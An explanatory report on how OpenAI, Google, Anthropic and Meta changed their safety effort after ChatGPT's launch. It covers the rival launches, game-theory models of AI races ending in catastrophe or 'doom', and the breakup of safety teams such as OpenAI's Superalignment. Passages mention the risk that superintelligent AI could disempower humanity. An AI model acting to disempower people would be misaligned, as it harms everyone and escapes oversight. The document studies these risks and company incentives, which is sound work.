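# How AI Companies' Safety Effort Changed After ChatGPT Intensified Competition

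## What did ChatGPT's launch change, and what counts as safety effort?

The San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in ordinary conversation, on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, software trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, which can then write essays, computer code and answers to questions. Google, Meta and the start-up Anthropic had already built comparable models, but few members of the public could use them. Over the next five months, Google reassigned staff across several departments and merged its two AI laboratories, Microsoft put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and Google, Meta and Anthropic each released a language model or chatbot.

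OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are frontier developers, meaning that the AI models they train are among the most capable in the world. All four also employ people to keep those models from doing harm. The rush that followed ChatGPT therefore raised the question of how their safety effort would change. Safety effort means the people, money, computing power, testing time and restraint that a company uses to prevent harm from its models.

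Critics expected safety effort to shrink. In 2023, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organisation, spoke of a race to the bottom. In such a race, companies cut safety because they fear losing to rivals that cut it first. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) similarly charged that the founding principles of OpenAI and Anthropic were giving way to a fight for market share. Competition can also produce a race to the top, in which rivals copy or outdo one another's safety practices to win customers, staff or reputation. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) described Anthropic's safety-first stance as both its strongest differentiator and its biggest constraint, so both pressures can evidently act on one company at once.

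### The four companies in autumn 2022

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, struck a $1 billion deal with Microsoft, and had about 375 employees by early 2023. These details come from a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, reprinted in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023). The subsidiary was "capped-profit", meaning it limited investors' returns, and the non-profit still governed it, as OpenAI (2023) repeated when it took further investment from Microsoft. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI could bring almost unimaginable benefits and, in the worst case, could kill us all.

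Google had the deeper research record. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. It had two AI laboratories, Google Brain in its research division and DeepMind, a London company it bought in 2014. It also had a chatbot, LaMDA, but let only small groups try it. Grant and Metz, writing in the New York Times in December 2022, thought LaMDA could rival ChatGPT. Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Google's vice president of research, Zoubin Ghahramani, said in an interview that it would not be responsible for Google to let people produce AI-generated material on a mass scale without controls (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, Associated Press).

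But Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Grant and Metz noted that advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives the user less reason to click on an ad. False or offensive answers could also damage Google's brand. The company's tolerance for internal criticism was limited too. O'Brien recalled that it had already ousted prominent researchers who were examining the technology's risks. Google's restraint before November 2022 therefore came partly from conscience and partly from self-protection, so not all of it should count as safety effort.

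Before ChatGPT's launch, Facebook's parent company, Meta, had released a chatbot called BlenderBot, which flopped. It had also released another language model, Galactica, and taken it down after three days. Meta laid off 11,000 employees weeks before the launch, according to Fortune (2023). Those layoffs cannot have been a response to ChatGPT, and other teams that lost people in this period may also have lost them for unrelated reasons.

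Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, the youngest of the four, in 2021. It described its work as research into "helpful, honest, and harmless" AI systems. It had its own assistant, Claude, but chose not to release it in 2022.

### A launch in thirteen days

OpenAI's launch was itself a competitive move. Roose reports that executives told staff in mid-November to release a chatbot within two weeks. The company had spent the year preparing a stronger model, GPT-4, which it had tested for months and planned to release in early 2023. Some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. They also thought that releasing an older model quickly would bring in feedback useful for GPT-4. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot that used an improved version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and OpenAI released it thirteen days later. Roose's sources were anonymous current and former employees,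 and OpenAI declined to comment.

ChatGPT launched so quietly that many OpenAI employees outside the project missed it, including some in safety roles, according to 2023 reporting that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his website. Staff who did know ran a betting pool on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but the real number passed one million within five days. The episode suggests that few people at OpenAI thought the release was a big enough decision to involve the whole company. The product still had safeguards. OpenAI (2022) described a filter that warned about or blocked some unsafe content, and training that made the model refuse inappropriate requests.

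Estimates of how fast ChatGPT grew differ by a factor of three. In *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, Hu (2023) reported for Reuters that the investment bank UBS estimated 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, a record for a consumer application. UBS's figure for the end of December was 57 million, according to ITIF (2023), a Washington think tank. Roose's sources gave lower figures of just over 30 million users in early February and five million visits a day, compared with UBS's 13 million daily visitors. Willison (2023) found the lower user number much more reliable because the higher one rested on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic from outside. He is probably right, but it makes little difference to what happened next, since even 30 million users was fast growth compared with Instagram, which took nearly a year to reach 10 million.

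### How rivals responded, December 2022 to April 2023

Google moved first, and its management declared a "code red", an internal emergency. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reported that Google changed course within nine days of ChatGPT's launch. Lawyers under Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had spent weeks preparing a meeting of senior executives about the safety of Google's products. Then Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, decided to ready a set of AI products immediately. Walker told his team to make new slides, because he now had to persuade the executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council to drop their usual caution.

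The reorganisation directly affected safety staff. Grant and Metz reported, from a memo and an audio recording, that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups. Until a conference in May, teams from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with abuse of Google's products) and elsewhere were to help develop and release AI products. This is the clearest early sign of safety people changing jobs because of ChatGPT. However, Grant and Metz gave no headcount, and a Trust and Safety specialist who joins a product team may well still do safety work by looking for that product's faults.

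Google's executives still showed some caution. They considered capping prototypes at 500,000 users and warning those users about false or offensive output, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*, which drew on the same reporting. One executive said in a meeting that smaller organisations had "fewer concerns" about releasing such tools.

A January 2023 New York Times report, reprinted by the Deccan Herald, gave more detail from a slide presentation. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had returned to review the company's AI strategy. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features. For the search demonstration, it would prioritize accurate facts, safety and removing misinformation. It set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hate,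 toxicity, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them, for instance by blocking certain words. The same month, its parent company, Alphabet, announced about 12,000 job cuts, following a pandemic hiring spree and amid concerns about a slowing economy.

On 23 January Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new multiyear investment, which Microsoft (2023) described only as "multibillion dollar" and Roose put at $10 billion. Microsoft would supply all of OpenAI's computing and build OpenAI's models into its own products.

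On 6 February Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, said that "trusted testers" would get it before the wider public, and that Google would use outside feedback and internal testing to make sure its answers met a high bar for safety. The next day Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using an OpenAI model more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the audience, "A race starts today" (Michigan Public, 2023). The chatbot opened as a limited preview with a waitlist, and Microsoft (2023) planned to extend it to millions of people within weeks.

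Meta followed on 24 February with LLaMA, a family of language models for researchers. It granted access case by case under a noncommercial licence to prevent misuse, according to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). The licence was not open source in the usual sense, although Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) described it that way. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, combined the company's work on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text or images, into one product group to "turbocharge" it, according to Barinka's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars* (2023).

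Anthropic released Claude to the public on 14 March, after some months of closed testing with partner companies including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo. OpenAI presented GPT-4 at the same time, which somewhat overshadowed the announcement of Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI*. A week later, on 21 March, Google opened a public waitlist for Bard (Fortune, 2023).

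The last of these changes, and the largest reorganisation, came on 20 April, when Google merged Brain and DeepMind into a single unit, Google DeepMind, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. In a note to staff, which Google DeepMind (2023) published, he promised to build AI "safely and responsibly" and in the next sentence called for greater speed and simpler decision-making. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, presented the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind.

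ChatGPT was open to anyone from its first day. Rival companies hurried to release their own products but kept some of the usual precautions. They released most of these products in stages, through trusted testers, waitlists, a research licence or a closed trial.

Four years later the commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described the frontier as a race between two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, each worth more than a trillion dollars. Google still releases frontier models too, so this description understates its position. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has absorbed the AI company xAI, have spent billions trying to catch up, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026).

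### Four measures of safety effort

Nobody can observe safety effort as a single quantity, but outsiders can track four proxies for it, each of which can mislead in a different way.

**Staff and resources** are the people who work on safety and the money and computing power they get. They can be measured as a safety level, which is the absolute amount, or as a safety share, which is safety's fraction of the company's total resources. The two can move in opposite directions. If a company with 10 of its 100 people on safety grows to 1,000 people with 50 on safety, its safety level rises fivefold while its safety share halves, from 10% to 5%. The level matters more if safety research is a fixed list of problems to solve, and the share matters more if the need for safety research grows with the company's models and products. Job titles can also mislead, because a team can keep its name and size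 while its members do something else, as the reassignments at Google show.

**Testing and release decisions.** Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before a company offers it to users. A submission to the OECD, apparently from Google, distinguishes two main forms. Evaluations mostly measure risks the developer already knows about, while red-teaming, in which people attack the model to see what goes wrong, also looks for unknown risks. The company then has to decide whether the results are good enough. Google (2026) says that a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind approves its new models and that other reviews cover the applications that use them. The decision includes how to release a model as well as when, so a waitlist or a research licence counts as restraint. Testing time is the easiest part to compare, but a shorter test is not always worse, since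 automated tools can do in hours what once took people weeks.

Written commitments are mainly frontier safety frameworks, in which a company sets out which model abilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. None of the four companies had one when ChatGPT came out, although Google had published a looser set of AI Principles in 2018. Any count of these frameworks therefore starts at zero and can only rise at first. A framework's requirements are more informative than its existence. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which makes the company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do.

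**Published research.** Companies publish safety research papers and, with each major model, usually a system card, a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some call it a model card, as Meta did with LLaMA. Publication is the most visible of the four measures and perhaps the least direct. A company can become more secretive and publish less while doing as much safety research as before, or it can publish a long system card describing tests that did not affect the release.

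The four can change in different directions. A company could write a stricter framework and shorten its tests in the same year. Whether its safety effort rose or fell would then depend on how much weight one gave to each.

### Where safety work shades into product work

The word "safety" covers at least five kinds of work. Alignment aims to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Misuse prevention keeps people from using a model to do harm, as Meta hoped to do by vetting applicants for LLaMA. Security protects the model and its data from theft or tampering. Content moderation filters out hateful, violent or false material. Ethics, as companies use the term, deals mostly with bias and fairness.

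In early 2023, companies used the word "safety" for different mixtures of concerns. Microsoft's list of safeguards for Bing covered misinformation, content blocking, data safety and discriminatory content. These are mostly matters of content moderation and ethics, although the announcement of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI two weeks earlier had praised OpenAI's alignment research. A slide presentation at Google listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the primary risks, according to the Deccan Herald. At least two of those are as much legal risks to Google as risks to anyone else.

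West and many alignment researchers disagree about priorities as well as vocabulary. West argued that threats already present should come ahead of "far-flung concerns". Many alignment researchers would reverse that order because they fear an irreversible disaster. If a company closes an ethics team of 20 and hires 40 people for alignment, West could reasonably say that it has cut safety, and an alignment researcher that it has doubled it. A claim that safety effort rose or fell is hard to assess without knowing which kind of work it covers.

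A harder problem is that some safety work is also product work. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made ChatGPT possible. According to OpenAI, human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. The trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used those rankings to build a second model, the reward model, which scores any new answer by how highly people would probably rate it. The company then adjusted the chatbot over several rounds so that its answers earned higher scores.

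This procedure taught ChatGPT to follow a conversation, admit mistakes and turn down inappropriate requests. OpenAI credited it with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful output, and it was also a large part of why people enjoyed using the product. The trainers' wages cannot sensibly be split between safety and product work, because the same rankings served both. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) made this overlap a selling point, reporting that early customers found Claude less likely to produce harmful outputs, easier to converse with and easier to steer.

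The overlap has limits, and OpenAI had run into them by 2022. It admitted in the launch post that training a model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it could answer correctly. Earlier that year, OpenAI had released its image generator, DALL-E 2, with many safeguards. It blocked words related to graphic violence or nudity, and OpenAI adjusted it so that a request for a picture of a chief executive would also produce women. According to Roose, these measures prevented trouble, but some executives, including Altman, found them heavy-handed, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT more freedom on politics, sex and religion. Users probably disagreed about whether that was an improvement or a lapse.

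A company competing for customers has a strong commercial reason to fund safety work that also makes its chatbot more pleasant or reliable, so an increase in that work is weak evidence that the company cares more about safety than before. Other safety work earns it little or nothing. Delaying a release by three months to finish testing loses sales. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon checks for a capability that almost no customer wants, and rivals can use published safety methods for free. If competition does reduce safety effort, the reduction is most likely to appear in these kinds of work.

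## What does economic theory predict when more firms compete?

Most formal models of an AI race predict that each firm will put less of its effort into safety as more firms compete. But this prediction depends on assumptions about who suffers from an accident and whether customers can see how safe a product is. Under other assumptions, safety effort rises with competition, or falls and then recovers. Most of the models solve for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm could do better by changing only its own.

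### A toy example

An invented example shows how competition can reduce safety effort. Suppose that n identical firms compete for one market. Each puts a fraction s of its effort into speed and the rest, 1 − s, into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its own s divided by the sum of all the firms' s. The winner profits only if nothing goes wrong, which has probability 1 − s.

If R stands for the rivals' combined speed, a firm's expected payoff is s/(s + R) × (1 − s). A little more speed raises the chance of winning but lowers the chance that the win pays. The firm does best where these two effects, in proportional terms, cancel out:

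1/s − 1/(s + R) = 1/(1 − s)

Identical firms choose the same s in equilibrium, so s + R equals ns. Substituting this and multiplying both sides by ns(1 − s) gives (n − 1)(1 − s) = ns, and therefore

s = (n − 1)/(2n − 1)

The safety share falls from 67% with two firms to 56% with five, because each firm has more of the market left to gain by speeding up. If the firms split the market equally, each of two firms can gain at most another half of it, while each of five can gain up to four-fifths.

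Now suppose that buyers can see how safe each product is and care about it, so that a firm's chance of winning is proportional to s(1 − s) instead of s. The condition for the best choice becomes

(1 − 1/n) × [1/s − 1/(1 − s)] = 1/(1 − s)

Multiplying by ns(1 − s) again gives (n − 1)(1 − 2s) = ns, so s = (n − 1)/(3n − 2). The safety share is now 75% with two firms and 69% with five. Making safety visible therefore raises the share for any number of firms, but adding firms still lowers it. Even if buyers weighed safety three times as heavily, with chances proportional to s(1 − s)³, the share would fall from 83% to 81%. In this example, safety rises with competition only if the new firms also make safety easier to see. The share would rise from 67% to 69% if a market went from two firms with hidden safety to five with visible safety.

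The industry's total safety effort still rises as more firms compete. If every firm has 1,000 employees and safety is hidden, two firms have about 1,333 people working on safety between them, and five have about 2,778. But the chance that the winner's product fails rises from 33% to 44%, because in this example risk depends on the share of employees who work on safety, which falls.

The example is highly simplified. It assumes that a firm that has an accident loses only the prize it would have won, and that the accident does not harm its rivals. The published models differ mainly in how they change these two assumptions.

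### Why more rivals could mean less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the oldest of these models, describes n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

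Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and the expected loss balance at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level of safety, or total safety if the figure exceeds 1. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety of 1/2 and cause a disaster half the time, while five teams choose 1/5 and cause a disaster 80% of the time.

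More teams also always raise the danger when every team knows the others' capabilities, because the leader cuts safety more the closer the runner-up is. But if each team knows only its own capability, more teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With e = 1 and μ = 10, the formula gives a disaster probability of 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

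Armstrong and colleagues found that teams behave most safely when they know nothing about one another. A later analysis, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, qualifies that result. Teams compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race, but they may cut corners to win if they learn they are close. Since Google already had a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT, ChatGPT's launch probably showed OpenAI and Google that they were close.

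The 2013 model has one winner, one decision and no customers, so it fits a final race to a decisive technology better than it fits the sale of chatbots. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models a race, in this case to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. In the model, when more firms share the same industry-wide pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

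This model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, firms keep racing even though they can expect to lose. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but they reduce the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the critical number and increase it when the number is above. This makes the years after ChatGPT harder to interpret, because billions from investors and new rivals arrived at the same time.

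A year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), one of the three, Mattias Polborn, had reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of firms. His model uses the same kind of rule for winning as the toy example, but a catastrophe hits every firm, and its probability depends only on the most reckless one. A firm that is more careful than its rivals gives up its chances of winning without making anyone safer. All firms therefore end up equally careful, and the firm that most wants to win determines how careful they all are.

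In Polborn's model, the danger arises when a second firm enters and falls as more firms join. The benefit of slightly loosening one's restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of firms. This is 0.25 for two firms and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage rarely decides a contest among many firms. The loss from a catastrophe stays almost as large. In the toy example, by contrast, a firm risks only its expected prize, which shrinks as rivals enter, so the firm becomes less cautious.

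Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that adding a third firm reduces recklessness only if firms care less about winning than about avoiding a catastrophe. If they care more about winning, a third firm increases recklessness, as in the Chicago model. A company that takes human extinction seriously should care more about avoiding a catastrophe, while one that sees accidents mainly as bad publicity probably cares more about winning.

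These models concern how firms divide their effort. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead held safety effort fixed at 5% of each lab's computing power and asked how fast labs would develop AI. His model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be 4.1%. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety, the probability of catastrophe in the race would still be 53.6%.

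Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example, so they are inputs rather than forecasts. The comparison still shows how a company could keep its safety share constant and become less careful by moving faster. In his model, adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

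As well as changing the number of firms, ChatGPT's launch showed existing developers how large the market might be and how much they could lose if another company succeeded. In Polborn's model, a larger prize increases recklessness whatever the number of firms, and greater enmity does the same in the 2013 model, at least until teams have no precautions left to cut. Theory therefore supports the prediction of less safety after November 2022 more strongly than the disagreement about a third or fifth competitor would suggest.

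### When rivals wait for each other

Some companies may delay a product for competitive reasons. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product immediately or test it first and release it in a second period. The first firm to release keeps more than half of the market later. If its product is unsafe and causes harm, a firm pays part of the cost and can then withdraw the product.

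An example shows how this produces a race to the bottom. Suppose a firm with the whole market earns 1 per period from a safe product and loses 5 from an unsafe one. There is a 20% chance that both firms' products are unsafe, and testing always detects the problem. A firm that releases first keeps 80% of the later market. If both firms test during the first period, they split the market in the second, and each expects 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A firm that skips testing while its rival waits expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 in the first period and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the second. The total is 0.44, which is more than 0.4, so it skips testing. The rival then expects 0.16 if it waits and 0.3 if it releases at once, so it skips testing too. Both firms end up expecting 0.3, although each would have expected 0.4 if both had tested.

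When tests are less reliable, competition can instead delay release. If the two products are very similar, one firm's release teaches the other a good deal about its own risks. Each firm may then wait for the other to go first, even when their joint profit would be higher if both released at once. As the chance of an unsafe product grows, the outcome in this model shifts from rushed release to this kind of free-riding, and finally to neither firm releasing early, where competition makes no difference. Choi and colleagues also found cases with more than one equilibrium, in which a firm rushes only because it expects its rival to rush. They attribute these cases to "fear of missing out".

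A delayed release is therefore unclear evidence of safety effort, because the company may be running tests or waiting to see what happens to a competitor. The model also suggests that ChatGPT should have affected testing most where companies thought an early lead would last.

Firms may also restrain each other deliberately. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves independently at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the danger is low, both race at full speed. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader will stop until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate danger, either pattern can occur, so two industries with the same firms and risks could behave differently.

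Secrecy makes this kind of restraint harder. If a firm can hide its newest capabilities for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Openness about capabilities therefore improves safety in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but usually reduces it in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model. This is largely because teams in the 2013 model choose once, while firms in the newer one can observe each other and change course. Frontier developers do adjust to one another, which favours the newer model on this point. But it assumes that safety progress arrives on its own, so it cannot predict what happens to safety budgets.

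Researchers disagree about whether one firm can start the slowdown by itself. According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to investing more in safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, however, when one lab adopts the coordinated pace, the others slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would under a rule for every lab. In both accounts, a company has a reason to call for common rules while it continues to race, so such calls do not show that it has slowed down.

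### When customers pay for safety

The argument for a race to the top, which Anthropic has used to support its own policy, starts from the version of the toy example in which safety is visible. Such a race can begin only if outsiders can tell which company is safer and care enough to change supplier or employer.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the most detailed model of such demand. In it, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency.

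As the number of agencies grows, each one sells and earns less, so it gains less from avoiding accidents and wants less safety. The provider, however, can recover the cost of one round of safety training from more customers, so it invests more. The total amount of safety training is whichever is larger, the amount the agencies would choose alone or the amount the provider supplies. The total therefore falls at first, along with the agencies' spending, then rises once the provider's amount is larger, forming a U-shape, the reverse of the inverted-U.

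Tsoy also found something close to a race to the top among the agencies. Each wants fewer costly accidents than its competitors have, and together they spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may still spend too little, because part of the benefit goes to its customers.

These results apply only loosely to OpenAI and its rivals. The competitors in the model are the agencies, while frontier developers correspond to the provider, and the model has only one provider. Tsoy argued that several providers would charge lower fees but invest the same amount. That seems hasty, because a provider invests more when it has more customers, and competing providers would have to divide the customers. Tsoy also excluded catastrophic risks, so the model is best read as an account of everyday failures, such as toxic replies or false advice, where a customer can see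 the damage and seek compensation.

### The inverted-U

The inverted U comes from research on innovation, not safety. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by profit margins, with thinner margins meaning more competition. Patenting rose with competition up to about the median level and then fell. Because innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, they also used privatisations, European trade liberalisation and antitrust decisions to isolate changes in competition that came from outside the industry, and they still found an inverted U.

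Aghion and colleagues' explanation involves two opposing forces. Each industry in their model has two firms, which improve their technology step by step, and the follower is never more than one step behind. When the two are level, fierce competition leaves both with little profit, so each gains more by pulling ahead. They call this the "escape-competition effect". In their formula, a level firm's rate of innovation rises with the intensity of competition, Δ. The rate is √(h² + 2Δπ) − h, where π is a leader's profit and h is how easily a follower can copy.

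The other force, called the "Schumpeterian effect" after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, makes a firm that has fallen behind innovate less, because fierce competition reduces the profit it would earn by catching up and sharing the market with an equal. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate, so industries stay level for a long time and the escape-competition effect dominates. When competition is intense, one firm soon pulls ahead, and industries spend most of their time with one leader and one discouraged follower, so further competition reduces innovation overall. The curve is steeper in industries whose firms are technologically close.

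This economic model can be applied to AI safety in two ways, which lead to different predictions. If safety helps sell products, closely matched developers should invest in it to stand out, until thin profits or little hope of catching up make them stop. If innovation means more capable AI models, the rising part of the curve describes faster development, which may well reduce testing time. The first interpretation suits a chatbot's reliability, while the second suits tests of whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons. Each industry in the economic model always has two firms, so "more competition" means stronger price competition rather than more firms.

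### What to look for after 2022

None of these models includes system cards or written safety frameworks, so predictions about commitments and publications are extrapolations. Race-to-the-bottom theories imply that a company will avoid promises that bind it alone, prefer ones with a competitor clause, and publish safety work when doing so requires little sacrifice or makes it look good. In a race to the top, outsiders use commitments and detailed publications to learn which company is safer, so rivals should copy the strictest examples.

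Some findings would distinguish the theories better than others. Growth in safety staff fits both a race to the top and a race to the bottom if the companies as a whole grow faster. A drop in tests for dangers that customers cannot see, alongside more work on reliability, would fit a race to the bottom with some demand for safety. The inverted-U is the easiest to fit after the fact because almost any rise in safety effort followed by a fall resembles it, so supporting it requires separate evidence that competition was still increasing when the fall began.

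| Theory | Staff and resources | Testing and release | Written commitments | Published research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Safety share falls; level may rise | Shorter tests, earlier releases | Weaker promises, competitor clauses | Less that is costly or unflattering |
| Two rivals are the worst case | Share falls with the first close rival, then partly recovers | Most rushed with two leaders | Weakest with two leaders | No clear prediction |
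| Release timing | No clear prediction | Rush if an early lead lasts; delay if a rival's release is informative | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Mutual restraint | No clear prediction | Slower development as danger grows | Pauses that depend on rivals | More openness about internal models |
| Race to the top | Share rises for safety that outsiders can see | Longer tests, which companies advertise | Rivals copy the strictest policy | More, and more detailed |
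| U-shape from customer demand | Falls, then rises as business customers multiply | Same pattern, for everyday failures only | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Inverted-U, if safety sells | Rises, then falls as competition intensifies | Same pattern | Stricter, then looser | More, then less |

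## What happened to the safety teams at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta?

Since late 2023, OpenAI, Google and Meta have each broken up safety teams and moved many of the staff elsewhere in the company. Anthropic mostly expanded its teams, partly by hiring people who had left OpenAI. When OpenAI closed a team, its leader usually left or changed jobs, and other members joined different teams, sometimes to do similar work. The clearest job losses were at Meta, which cut risk-review staff in 2025 after automating much of their work.

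A team's closure is therefore weak evidence that the company has stopped doing its work. But a reorganisation can reduce safety effort if the people who stay get less computing power or lose the authority to delay a release.

| Company | Team | What the company did | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superalignment | Created July 2023, dissolved May 2024 | Both leaders left; those who stayed joined other research teams |
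| OpenAI | AGI Readiness | Closed October 2024 | Leader left; others moved to other teams |
| OpenAI | Mission Alignment | Created September 2024, disbanded early 2026 | Seven people moved to other teams; leader later resigned |
| OpenAI | Preparedness | Created late 2023, divided by subject in July 2026; OpenAI denies disbanding it | Head lost the post; apparently no job losses |
| Google | Responsible Innovation | Split up by January 2024 | Reviewers moved to Trust and Safety |
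| Google | Responsible AI research | Moved to Google DeepMind in April 2024 | Moved with their work |
| Meta | Responsible AI | Broken up November 2023 | Most moved to the generative AI product group |
| Meta | Risk review | Partly automated, then cut in October 2025 | Some lost their jobs |

### Superalignment at OpenAI

In the first year after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI created new safety teams. Its head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023, writing on LinkedIn that the job had become harder to combine with family life since the launch. According to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relayed a report by the technology publication The Information, OpenAI gave up looking for a successor and replaced his division with three teams. Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Preparedness would assess their dangers, and Superalignment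 would study how to align AI smarter than humans.

OpenAI had announced the Superalignment team that July, led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, the announcement warned that superintelligent AI could disempower humanity or even cause its extinction. The technical problem was that reinforcement learning from human feedback stops working once a model's answers are too hard for people to check. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years.

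The team lasted less than a year. In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two of the team's researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said that he had only shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that his memo to the board about weak security had also counted against him. Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research, a change that had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

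Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and he did not criticise the company. A month later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which says its only product will be a safe superintelligence.

Leike was far more critical. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. He wanted OpenAI to devote much more of its effort to security, monitoring, preparedness, safety and the effects of AI on society, and said his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*, a CNBC report republished by NBC DFW, quotes his posts at length.

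Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, then posted a longer reply that he and Altman had both signed. They wrote that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns and that it had made the world more aware of the risks of AGI.

Five people familiar with the team's work supported Leike's complaint about computing power in interviews with Fortune (2024). They said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when the board fired Altman and reinstated him within days. Sutskever, a board member, had voted to fire him.

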